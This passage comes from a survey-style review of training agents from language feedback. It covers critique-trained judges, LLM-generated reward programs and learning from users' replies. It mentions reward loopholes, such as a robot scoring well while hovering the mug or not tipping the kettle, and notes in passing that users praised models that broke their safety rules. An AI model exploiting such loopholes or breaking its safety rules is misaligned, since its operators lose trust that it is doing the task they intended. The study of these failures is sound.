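Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried two harder tasks, with one of the researchers as the evaluator. Ten comments raised the reward of a simulated robot arm by 40%, while ten comparisons did much less. On a Rubik's cube, the goal was an orange X on the front face. The agent succeeded after ten comments, made no real progress with ten comparisons, and got stuck with three of the five squares correct when it trained on a hand-written reward for each correct square. However, all ten comments stated the goal outright, which a comparison cannot do, so the result shows the value of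 describing a goal more than that of criticising attempts.

*Text2Grad* (2025) applies the same idea to written answers. Its reward model writes a critique of an answer and marks individual parts of the answer as positive or negative.

### Training judges on written criticism

Many developers train language models using a second language model as the reward model. It reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Developers usually train this judge by rewarding it for picking the answer that people preferred. But with only two options, it can often be right for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 44% for one specialised 7-billion-parameter judge.

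Their remedy is to reward the judge for matching a human critique as well. A wrong choice earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with those of a human critic. The overlap measure falls when the judge misses the critic's points or adds its own. GPT-5-mini compares the points. On 49 hand-labelled examples, it identified sound critiques correctly 86% of the time with the human critique as a reference, but only 49% of the time without it.

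Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest of their 164,000 examples, and kept updating that model as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only to examples with human critiques had worked worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus improved the judge's accuracy modestly. Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% without the bonus. But the seven scores they list average 63.4%, which makes the gain about 2 points. The effect on a model trained with the judge looks larger. Four other language models compared its answers with those of a model trained with the judge that lacked the bonus. They preferred the first model's answers in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%, with the rest ties.

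Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested more directly whether words add anything to scores. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, writing a critique of each story and giving it a score out of 100. Training directly on these scores took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the stories' scores by 39 points. Ye and Benton then tried to match this improvement with a reward model based on Qwen3-8B itself and trained on a smaller number of the expert's critiques. They updated the reward model every few hundred steps with critiques of the latest stories.

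This approach recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings, and all of it with 3 times fewer. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned research experiments, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores failed much sooner, and within 200 steps of every refresh the stories were getting worse in the expert's opinion. That model had as many gradings as the critique-trained version that used the most. Training on the critiques alone worked as well as training on both critiques and scores.

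This is good evidence that the critiques contained information the scores did not. Part of the difference may have arisen because the score-only model could not reason in writing before it gave a number. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may be less consistent than Claude.

### Objections to learning from comments

Critics can point out that people often refer to things the translator does not know about. In the grid experiment, one participant told the agent to follow the grey path, which was what the agent was trying to find. Another told it to go back to its first attempt, which was not in the prompt. Supporters reply that brief instructions help a great deal. With them, 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of labels derived from comparisons. The instructions also increased the overlap between labels derived from different people's comments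 on the same routes, but only from 10% to 22%.

Some of that disagreement arises because people comment on different things. A supervisor who writes about the stock check may not mention that the agent also failed to identify the customer. Silence could mean approval, indifference or oversight. The pragmatic pupil treated unmentioned features as unimportant, which helped in a game where teachers named the valuable objects. In the shop, the same assumption could teach the agent that identity checks do not matter. It is safer to leave unmentioned states at their starting estimate, as in the grid experiment, and to collect more comments as the agent changes. Once the agent checks the stock reliably, the supervisor is more likely to notice its other mistakes.

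Praise is harder to interpret because it depends on what the speaker expected. A teacher may write "great job" when a beginner collects two good objects and three bad ones, and the regression will raise the weights of all five. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* also raises the possibility that teachers respond to what the pupil seems to want rather than to what it did. People may also stop criticising once the result is good enough. When an evaluator in the Rubik's cube experiment asked for an Italian flag, the agent levelled off at a reward of 6.67 out of a possible 7.88.

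One reply is to ask people for descriptions, since "yellow is bad" is true for both a beginner and an expert. Another is to treat praise as an advantage, as COACH does, because an advantage already measures how much better an action was than expected.

The translating model also makes mistakes. Even with instructions, about three labels in ten were wrong. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the same comments to five language models and found that 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, against 43% of those that only one produced. A designer could therefore keep only the labels that most models produce. Using a better translator also helps. With the same comments, the share of runs that found the exact path ranged from 9.8% with GPT-3.5 to 31.4% with the best model tested. Newer models should do better still, but no translator can recover information that the speaker left out.

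### What feedback can and cannot determine

Even perfect feedback may fit more than one reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much unlimited feedback reveals about the reward, assuming the learner correctly models how people produce that feedback. They analysed ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, but not comments.

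Suppose a trainer scores every possible attempt, from start to finish, by its exact discounted return. In the five-state corridor, adding the potentials did not change the return of any attempt, so no one can tell from the trainer's scores whether the reward includes the shaping.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such scores determine the reward except for the rewards of moves the agent can never reach and any potential-based shaping whose potential is zero at the start. For comparisons of whole attempts, the starting potential can be any number, as long as it is the same in every starting state. If the trainer never makes a mistake, the scale of the reward also remains unknown. Random mistakes help if the trainer makes more of them when two attempts are close in value, because the error rate then shows how large the difference is.

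None of this matters if the designer only wants the best policy in the same environment, because neither shaping nor rescaling changes which policy is best. However, the learned reward might still contain an unhelpful potential that slows training.

The ambiguity does matter in two situations. The first is when outcomes depend on chance and the feedback consists only of error-free comparisons. A supervisor may rank making both changes first, changing only the address second, and changing nothing last. Values of 1, 0.2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0.9 and 0. If the agent must choose between a certain change of address and an even chance of making both changes or none, it should take the chance under the first set of values and the certain change under the second.

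The second is when the environment changes after training. If the practice shop never runs out of stock, ratings of attempts there don't determine the reward for handling a shortage. Demonstrations determine even less about the reward. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B, so an expert would behave the same way under both. If A becomes nine times as likely as B, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and the best behaviour may differ between the two.

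Comments may reduce some of this ambiguity. A supervisor can write "never promise a size that is out of stock" even if no practice customer asked for an out-of-stock size. Comments on single steps also resemble comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, and the analysis by Skalse and colleagues found that such comparisons can rule out the shaping ambiguity altogether. But these advantages depend on the translator and the reward model applying the comment correctly to situations nobody has rated.

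### The cost in human time

Each participant in the grid experiment received $10 for about half an hour. The 772 pieces of feedback, including comparisons and overall verdicts, cost roughly $260 and took roughly 13 hours, or about a minute each. An agent that learns a path from four comments therefore needs only a few minutes of a person's time. But Martín-Urcelay and colleagues count interactions, not minutes, and writing an average comment of 17 words probably takes longer than choosing between two routes. Someone also has to write a new translator prompt for each environment.

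Training language models takes far more feedback. The smallest successful set-up in the story-writing experiment used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each refresh. If a human expert took ten minutes to read and criticise a story, the first batch alone would take 500 hours. Directly grading 100,000 stories at the same pace would take nearly 17,000 hours.

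## The case for having a language model write the reward function

A designer can also describe the task to a language model in a sentence or two, list the variables that the simulator exposes, and have the model write the reward function as a short program. Supporters see two advantages over training a reward model. Nobody has to collect thousands of comments first, and anyone who can read code can check why the agent earned a reward and change a line that looks wrong.

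Proponents also doubt that people are especially good at designing rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% thought their rewards were suboptimal. Trial and error is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

### The search loop

Eureka automates it for simulated robots, using GPT-4:

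1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate agent trains on each program that runs without errors.
3. Eureka measures each trained agent with a task score, such as the robot's running speed or whether the door opened, and picks the best program.
4. A script turns that program's training statistics into text. It lists the task score and the value of each part of the reward at intervals during training.
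5. GPT-4 reads the program and the statistics and writes 16 modified versions, and the loop starts again.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, for a total of 400 programs per task. The modifications, called mutations by analogy with evolution, happen between training runs. The reward stays fixed within each run, so the agent never has to cope with a changing reward.

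The statistics matter because a task score of zero doesn't show what went wrong. When Ma and colleagues removed them and left only the task score, performance fell by 28.6% on average over nine tasks. The prompt also gives GPT-4 some rules of thumb, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop any part of the reward that hardly changes during training. Repeated mutation helped too, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 first attempts.

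### A reward program and one mutation

Here is an invented example. A robot arm should put a mug on a shelf, and the task score is 1 if the mug is standing on the shelf at the end. The first program might be:

```
reach  = exp(-5 * distance(hand, mug))
place  = 0.2 * exp(-5 * distance(mug, shelf))
reward = reach + place
```

Distances are in metres, and both terms grow as the distance shrinks. The training statistics might be as follows.

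| | Start of training | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| place | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Task score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has learned to rest its hand against the mug, and nothing more. If the mug is 60 cm from the shelf, moving it 10 cm closer raises the second term from 0.010 to 0.016, which is hardly noticeable next to the 0.96 for staying put. A sensible mutation changes two numbers:

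```
place  = 2 * exp(-1.5 * distance(mug, shelf))
```

The same 10 cm now raises the term from 0.81 to 0.94, about 20 times the earlier gain. Later mutations could add a new term, such as a penalty for moving too fast.

The new program is still flawed because it gives reward at every step, so a robot that holds the mug just above the shelf and never lets go receives about as much as one that puts it down. Eureka's agents train on the generated program alone, so it is a replacement reward, and the theorem about potentials does not protect against this flaw. Step 3 does, because the hovering robot gets a task score of 0 and the search drops its program as soon as another one scores higher. Language therefore supplies only part of the objective in Eureka, since GPT-4 proposes the rewards but a separately measured score determines which ones are kept.

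A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee could ask the model to write only a potential function, and then add the resulting shaping term to the task reward.

### Comments that revise the code

A language model can revise its reward program using human feedback instead of training statistics. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a reward program from an instruction, and an agent trains on it. A person then watches videos of the agent and comments on them. GPT-4 uses the comments to revise the program, and a new agent trains on the revised version.

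One instruction told a four-legged robot to lie down but did not specify which way up. After watching the result, the user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next agent got it right. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another with a robot arm, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had seen an expert's reward for a similar task before writing the first program. Without that example, the first programs were worse and comments improved them less.

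The comments came from the researchers themselves. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code, but they knew what kind of remark would help, so ordinary users may do less well.

### Searching a tree of programs

Eureka's prompt contains only the best program from the previous round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that this wastes information and can commit the search too early to a mediocre design. RF-Agent keeps every program in a tree, with each program below the one it was derived from. At each step it selects a program and has a language model write new versions of it. Depending on the prompt, the model changes the program's structure or only its weights, borrows parts from the best programs elsewhere in the tree, studies how the program's ancestors improved, or writes something deliberately different.

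To select a program, RF-Agent starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the branch with the highest value of:

Q + λ·(√(2·ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q is based on the task scores of the program and its descendants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N counts visits, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of how promising the program is, which helps early in the search, when every task score may be zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

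Suppose one program has Q = 1 and 10 visits, and its only sibling has Q = 0.6 and 2 visits. If we leave out v, their values at λ = 0.5 are 1.36 and 1.40, so the search tries the less-visited sibling. At λ = 0.1 the values are 1.07 and 0.76, so the search returns to the first program.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated robot tasks against Eureka and Revolve, which evolves a population of programs. On the first seven tasks, each method could try 80 programs. The scores below are for GPT-4o. A score of 0 matches the result of training directly on the task score, and 1 matches the result of training on the human expert's reward. The right-hand column is recalculated from the individual task results.

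| Reward written by | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, distorts the average. The expert's reward led to success 11% of the time and the task score alone 4%, so a gap of 7 percentage points counts as one unit. RF-Agent's success rate of 79% comes to almost 11 units. Without this task, RF-Agent's lead over the experts shrinks to about a third, and most of what remains comes from two tasks with robot hands. RF-Agent scored between 1.01 and 1.17 on the four tasks with walking and flying robots.

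The choice of search method mattered more with a weaker language model. Excluding the cabinet task, RF-Agent still averaged 1.25 with GPT-4o-mini, while Eureka fell to 0.83. The remaining ten tasks were two-handed, and each method used GPT-4o-mini and 512 programs. The expert rewards worked well on three of these tasks, including stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap. On those three, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the experts' success rate, while neither Eureka nor Revolve reached half of it.

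### How fair is the comparison with experts?

The main results favour rewards written by language models. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards equalled or beat expert rewards on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% after they capped extreme scores. Xie and colleagues found that generated rewards were about as good as expert ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

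The experts had built the benchmarks, so they knew the tasks well. But they published one reward per task, and the cabinet example suggests that some were barely adequate. A stricter test would give an expert the same 80 or 400 training runs as the search and the same score to aim for.

*Eureka* and *Text2Reward* both used learning-algorithm settings tuned for the expert rewards and left them unchanged for the generated rewards, which gave the expert rewards an advantage.

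The way Eureka and RF-Agent select rewards puts the expert's reward at a disadvantage. They try hundreds of programs, keep the one with the highest task score, and then compare it with the expert's reward on that same score, although with fresh training runs. The expert may also have wanted behavior that the score doesn't measure. In a door-opening task, for instance, Xie and colleagues found that a generated reward beat the expert's partly because it skipped the final stage, steadying the door.

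GPT-4 might have memorised the experts' code, but Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely because the benchmarks were released around or after its training cutoff. Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the expert ones. The newer models in RF-Agent's tests are more likely to have been trained on that code.

The searches take a lot of computation. A single Eureka search took up to a day on eight A100 graphics processors, and each task used five searches. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the need for repeated training. This much training is feasible because simulated robots can practise very fast, with thousands of copies running at once on a graphics processor. Training the shop's customer service agent 80 times to find a good reward would cost far more.

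Rewards written by experts and by language models combine well, which is perhaps the most useful finding for a designer. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from an expert's reward, the result was better than both the expert's reward and Eureka's own on every task they tried. They suggest that people are better at knowing which variables matter than at combining them into a formula.

### Variables the code cannot see

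A reward program can use only the variables it receives. Suppose a rescue robot delivers food and medical supplies, and its owner wants it to finish delivering one before starting the other. An ordinary reward program receives the current state and action. If neither records what the robot delivered last, the program cannot express this preference.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, asked GPT-4o for such programs anyway. It often made up a variable for the last delivery, which caused an error, or tried to infer the last delivery from the robot's current position. Their remedy is to have GPT-4o write two programs for an agent that works through a list of subtasks:

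- The *high-level* program receives the previous subtask, the current state and the next subtask. It rewards good choices of what to do next.
- The *low-level* program receives the state, the current subtask and the action. It rewards carrying out the subtask in the right way, such as avoiding hazards while carrying supplies.

With these inputs, the owner's rule takes one line, which subtracts a point if the next delivery is of a different type while some of the previous type remain. The agent trains on the sum of these rewards and the existing rewards for finishing the task and its subtasks. The generated terms need not be potential-based, so they could still distract the agent from the task. Qian and colleagues therefore discard every generated reward whose agent finishes the task too rarely. They use no score for the preferences themselves until the final evaluation.

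They tested the method on tasks with five to eight subtasks, some of which took up to 30 steps each. The table covers only the rewards that passed the filter and gives the share whose agents achieved the best possible combined score for the task and the preferences.

| Task | Preferences | One program | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | Finish one type first; avoid hazards while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
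| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between them; keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

These percentages come from small samples. The last row compares 13 of 14 rewards with 1 of 10. People who watched videos of the agents agreed with the results. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the delivery robots followed the preferences at 4.64 with two levels and 3.46 with one program.

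A designer could also solve the delivery problem by adding the last delivery to the state, much as Goyal and colleagues did with past actions. But missing variables are only part of the problem. In the salad task, one program had all the information it needed but had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion. With two levels, "chop onion" was the name of a subtask. However, someone must define the subtasks and their completion rewards in advance, and must also separate preferences about order from those about manner, which the two-level prompts did and the single prompt did not.

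### Preferences that no task score measures

The quality of a search's results depends on how well its task score measures the task. In one of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands should pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The score is 1 whenever the spout is close enough to the bucket, so a robot can get full marks without tipping the kettle. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch between score and quality when they taught a humanoid robot to run. They replaced the training statistics with a person's comments about its gait, and the resulting robot ran a little slower than the one with the best score. Most of the 20 students who compared videos of the two preferred the slower robot.

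*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no fixed task score. Paid annotators watch a robot arm and ask for whatever they like in their own words, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." GPT-4o first rewrites the request as a clear goal, using images of the robot's last attempt and the earlier requests. If someone wrote "can it start further back?" and then "no, get it to the center", the new goal includes both. GPT-4o then divides the goal into stages, and a second model, o1-mini, writes several reward programs. Agents train on a few of them, and the annotator picks a favourite and makes the next request.

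The annotators made 116 requests in 35 sequences, 80 for short tasks in which the agent controlled the arm directly and 36 for longer tasks, such as sorting objects into bins, in which it combined ready-made skills. After 86% of requests the annotators were more satisfied than before, and the agents' average success rate was 87%. But success means meeting the condition defined by the generated program. If the language model returns the old program almost unchanged after a request, the success rate can be high even though the annotator is disappointed.

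One annotator wanted the robot to push a ball along the table instead of lifting it. The annotator's favourite agent pushed the ball gently and had a success rate of zero, while the agents with high success rates all picked the ball up. Overall, the annotators' favourite had the highest success rate among the options only 66% of the time, so a search that selected by success rate would often have chosen a different agent.

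Srivastava and colleagues also compared their method with Eureka and Text2Reward. According to the *ROSETTA* project page, the older methods did as well or better on corrections that left the task unchanged, which made up a quarter of the requests. They did worse on the requests that changed the task, which were the majority. But each method had only one round to respond, and Eureka relies on several. In long conversations, ROSETTA can carry mistakes from one reward program to the next, because its prompt includes the previous program.

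Code is also better suited to robots than to conversation. In the shop, a program can easily check whether the agent looked up the stock before promising the larger jacket, because the tool calls are recorded. But no simple formula can measure whether an apology was tactful. The program would have to call a reward model to judge that, and reading the code would no longer be enough to find out why the agent earned its reward.

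## The case for taking rewards from ordinary dialogue

When an agent gives a customer a tactless apology, she often reacts to it in her next message, so nobody has to design a reward for tact by hand. She may also repeat a request that the agent misunderstood or correct a wrong order number. On this view, a deployed agent already receives feedback in nearly every reply, so developers do not have to pay people to rate or criticise transcripts.

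Such feedback is plentiful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% retried an earlier request with feedback, such as "make them creative". About 5% repeated a request without feedback, and only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

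### One reply, two signals

*OpenClaw-RL*, first published in March 2026, describes a system that trains an agent while people use it. The agent's model runs on a server, which collects each action and the message that follows it. Another language model, the judge, scores the action +1 if the task moved forward as expected, −1 if the user asked for a change or had to repeat the request, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The judge can score the same action several times, and the system uses the majority score.

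Suppose a user asks a coding agent how long a script waits before timing out. The agent answers "The timeout is 30 seconds" without opening the script, and the user writes, "you should have checked the file first". The system uses this reply in two ways.

First, it turns the reply into a score. If the judge votes −1, −1 and 0, the score is −1. The system uses this score itself as the advantage, because a live user sees only one answer per message and plain GRPO would need other attempts' scores for comparison. Here the update lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including harmless ones.

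Second, the judge turns the correction into a hint, such as "Open the script and read the setting before answering." The system adds the hint to the original request and runs the agent's own model over its old answer without generating new text. At each position in the answer, the system compares how likely each possible next token is with and without the hint. The invented numbers below are for the first token, where the model could start answering or start a command to open the file.

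| What the first token begins | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Log difference, capped at ±1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer "The timeout is…" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1 | −0.60 |
| A command to open the file | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Either of two other openings | 0.05 each | 0.05 each | 0 | 0 |

The advantage is the difference in log probability, capped and then multiplied by the original probability. The update therefore makes the agent less likely to answer straight away and more likely to open the file. By default, the system uses only the few tokens that were most likely without the hint (four in the main experiments). If opening the file had not been among them, the hint could not have directly raised its probability.

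A poor hint can destabilise training, so the judge writes three candidates and the system picks the one that least changes the list of most likely tokens. It then adds the two signals with equal weight. A reply like "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so it produces only a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use no score and show the model the user's raw reply instead of a hint.

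### Results with simulated users

A language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated all the users in the personal-agent experiments. It played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The tasks came from a set of school maths problems. Each session opened with a fixed message that did not mention the user's preference. The agent counted as adapted once its first answer met the preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took.

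| Method | One agent for all three users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee leave the model unchanged and add what they have stored about earlier sessions to the prompt. With a separate agent for each user, training was no faster than this simpler approach, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions against 13.4 with Mem0. Training had a clear advantage only when the users shared an agent, which could then also learn from the other two users' sessions. Sharing was easy here because the three users brought different tasks, so the agent could tell from the task which style to use, which would be harder with two students who had opposite tastes.

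The first version of the study used a different measure. According to The Decoder's article *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the student's personalisation score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight steps of training on both scores and hints. Either signal alone raised it to 0.25, though hints alone reached 0.72 after sixteen steps. In the revised version, training on hints alone was much slower than training on scores alone. Combining the two worked best in both versions, but it is not clear which signal contributes more.

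The simulated users also made learning easier than real ones would. Their preferences were simple to check, such as no bold text or numbered lists for the student and at least 100 tokens for the teaching assistant. They were also instructed to ask for a revision whenever an answer fell short. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on τ-bench. The simulated customers were too uniform and cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while real people objected. In *Lost in Simulation*, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

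*OpenClaw-RL* also covers longer tasks, in which the message after an action usually comes from a program rather than a person. In these tasks, each step's reward is the outcome reward plus the average of the judge's votes on that step, and the system compares this total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other attempts. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a step with an average vote of −1 in a successful attempt gets a reward of 0, while a step with an average vote of +1 in a failed attempt gets 1. The votes are a shaping term that is not potential-based, so a judge that keeps making the same mistake could change which policy is best.

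Adding step rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve competition maths problems. For an agent that operated a graphical interface, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.33 on the same tasks it had trained on. These results support learning from whatever follows an action, but they are limited evidence about conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses simulated customers' reactions to assign credit to the preceding steps, and reports that the gains depended on how informative those reactions were.

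Some evidence also comes from real users. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding agent on signals from people using it. When Cursor compared the new version with the old one, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Cursor says the training objective is noisy and that it takes large batches to see progress. OpenClaw-RL updated its personal agents after every 16 samples, which might be too few with real people.

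### Learning from logged conversations

Jin and colleagues trained on old conversations instead. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, has two variants. In both, a language model first reads a user's past messages and writes a *persona*, a description in up to five points of how that user likes the assistant to respond.

The first variant uses corrections. When a user retries a request with feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly. For example, if someone asks for an essay and then wants more statistics, the rewrite includes them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to favour the rewrite over the original, given the conversation and the persona, without converting the correction into a numerical score.

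The second variant covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

Jin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. To test the results, they had OpenAI's o3 judge new answers against ChatGPT's original ones from the user's point of view. Every model in the table receives the persona when it answers.

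| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Answers rewritten from scratch, without the feedback | 47.3% |
| Answers rewritten using the feedback | 54.9% |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 48.4% |
| Reward model that reads the persona | 52.5% |

Training on rewrites raised the win rate by about 24 points, but two-thirds of that gain also appeared when the model had not read the feedback, so the users' feedback itself added about 8 points. In a smaller test, ten people compared answers from the two trained models with those from the untrained Llama and preferred the trained models' answers 73% and 74% of the time.

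The set-up may have understated the value of the feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues replaced them with Llama's but kept the users' messages. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short may not fit Llama's essay.

Jin and colleagues simulated users for difficult reasoning because no public collection of real conversations covers it. For 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems, they generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", which did not give the right answer. Training on solutions rewritten using these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, each comment correctly identified the first wrong step because human annotators had already marked it. An ordinary user who needs help with a problem may be unable to find that step.

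### When feedback made models worse

The strongest evidence against this approach comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, the second from a website where people compare language models. Where a user had complained about an answer, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one based only on the original request and one that also used the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one set of replacements or the other.

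The trained models were tested on MT-Bench, whose questions average 92 tokens, and on WildBench, whose questions are more complex and average 499 tokens. Higher scores are better on both, but their scales differ.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
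| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely.

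*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe correctly answers the second message, but a model trained to give it in reply to the first learns to add a condition that the user has not yet stated.

Jin and colleagues used the same WildChat conversations and found that feedback made a larger difference when the judge was given the user's preferences. On two standard benchmarks, which aren't tied to a particular user, rewriting with feedback scored 35.2 and 51.2, compared with 34.7 and 50.0 for rewriting from scratch. Feedback seems to teach a model more about individual people than about answering well in general, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

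Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading and argue that the evaluation is at fault. They took good answers to maths and coding questions, planted an error in each, and asked models to improve the answers. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. With complaints from real conversations, it resolved 53% of the issues, compared with 26% without them.

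They then looked at the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. A strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It preferred the successful one only 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both, and 34% when the larger Gemini 3 Flash had. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore miss a real improvement.

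This is a good reason to distrust direct comparisons between revised answers, which Liu and colleagues also used. It explains the WildBench results less convincingly, because a language model also graded MT-Bench, where feedback helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the revisions. Their test for real conversations also checks whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours the model that had read it. The automatic verdicts agreed only weakly with human annotators' verdicts.

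### Why replies are noisy

Users can change their minds. Suppose the shop's agent orders the larger jacket as asked, and the customer then writes, "Actually, change it to blue." OpenClaw-RL's judge is instructed to treat a request for a change as negative feedback, so the agent would get −1 for a correct action. Users can also misremember what they asked for. One WildChat user requested "a 2000 word essay" and later complained, "i said 2000 + word".

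Satisfied people often say nothing. Jin and colleagues attribute the rarity of praise to users leaving once they have what they need. OpenClaw-RL can score an action only if something follows it, so an answer that successfully ends a conversation may produce no training signal. Its judge partly compensates by counting a user's move to the next step as success, but people also move on because they have given up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which classifies programmers' messages to a coding assistant, labels a message "cannot judge" when the programmer switches to an unrelated question or pastes in a new error without comment.

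The praise users do give can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that praise in LMSYS often came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and were pleased when it did.

Users may complain about something the agent did not cause. For example, a customer who is angry at a courier over a late parcel may direct that anger at the agent. Even when the agent is at fault, it may have made the mistake several turns earlier, while OpenClaw-RL's judge scores only the latest action. Sometimes the user's request was poor. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 for prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests, although WildChat showed no such difference.

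Users also disagree. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Similarly, 24% wanted explanations for beginners, while 60% wanted expert-level answers. The same answer can therefore get +1 from one person and −1 from another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as containing advice that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

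The judge also introduces errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every follow-up message in a set of conversations, only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints according to human annotators. Newer models should do better, but some dissatisfaction may not be visible in the text. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a bad answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 17.8%.

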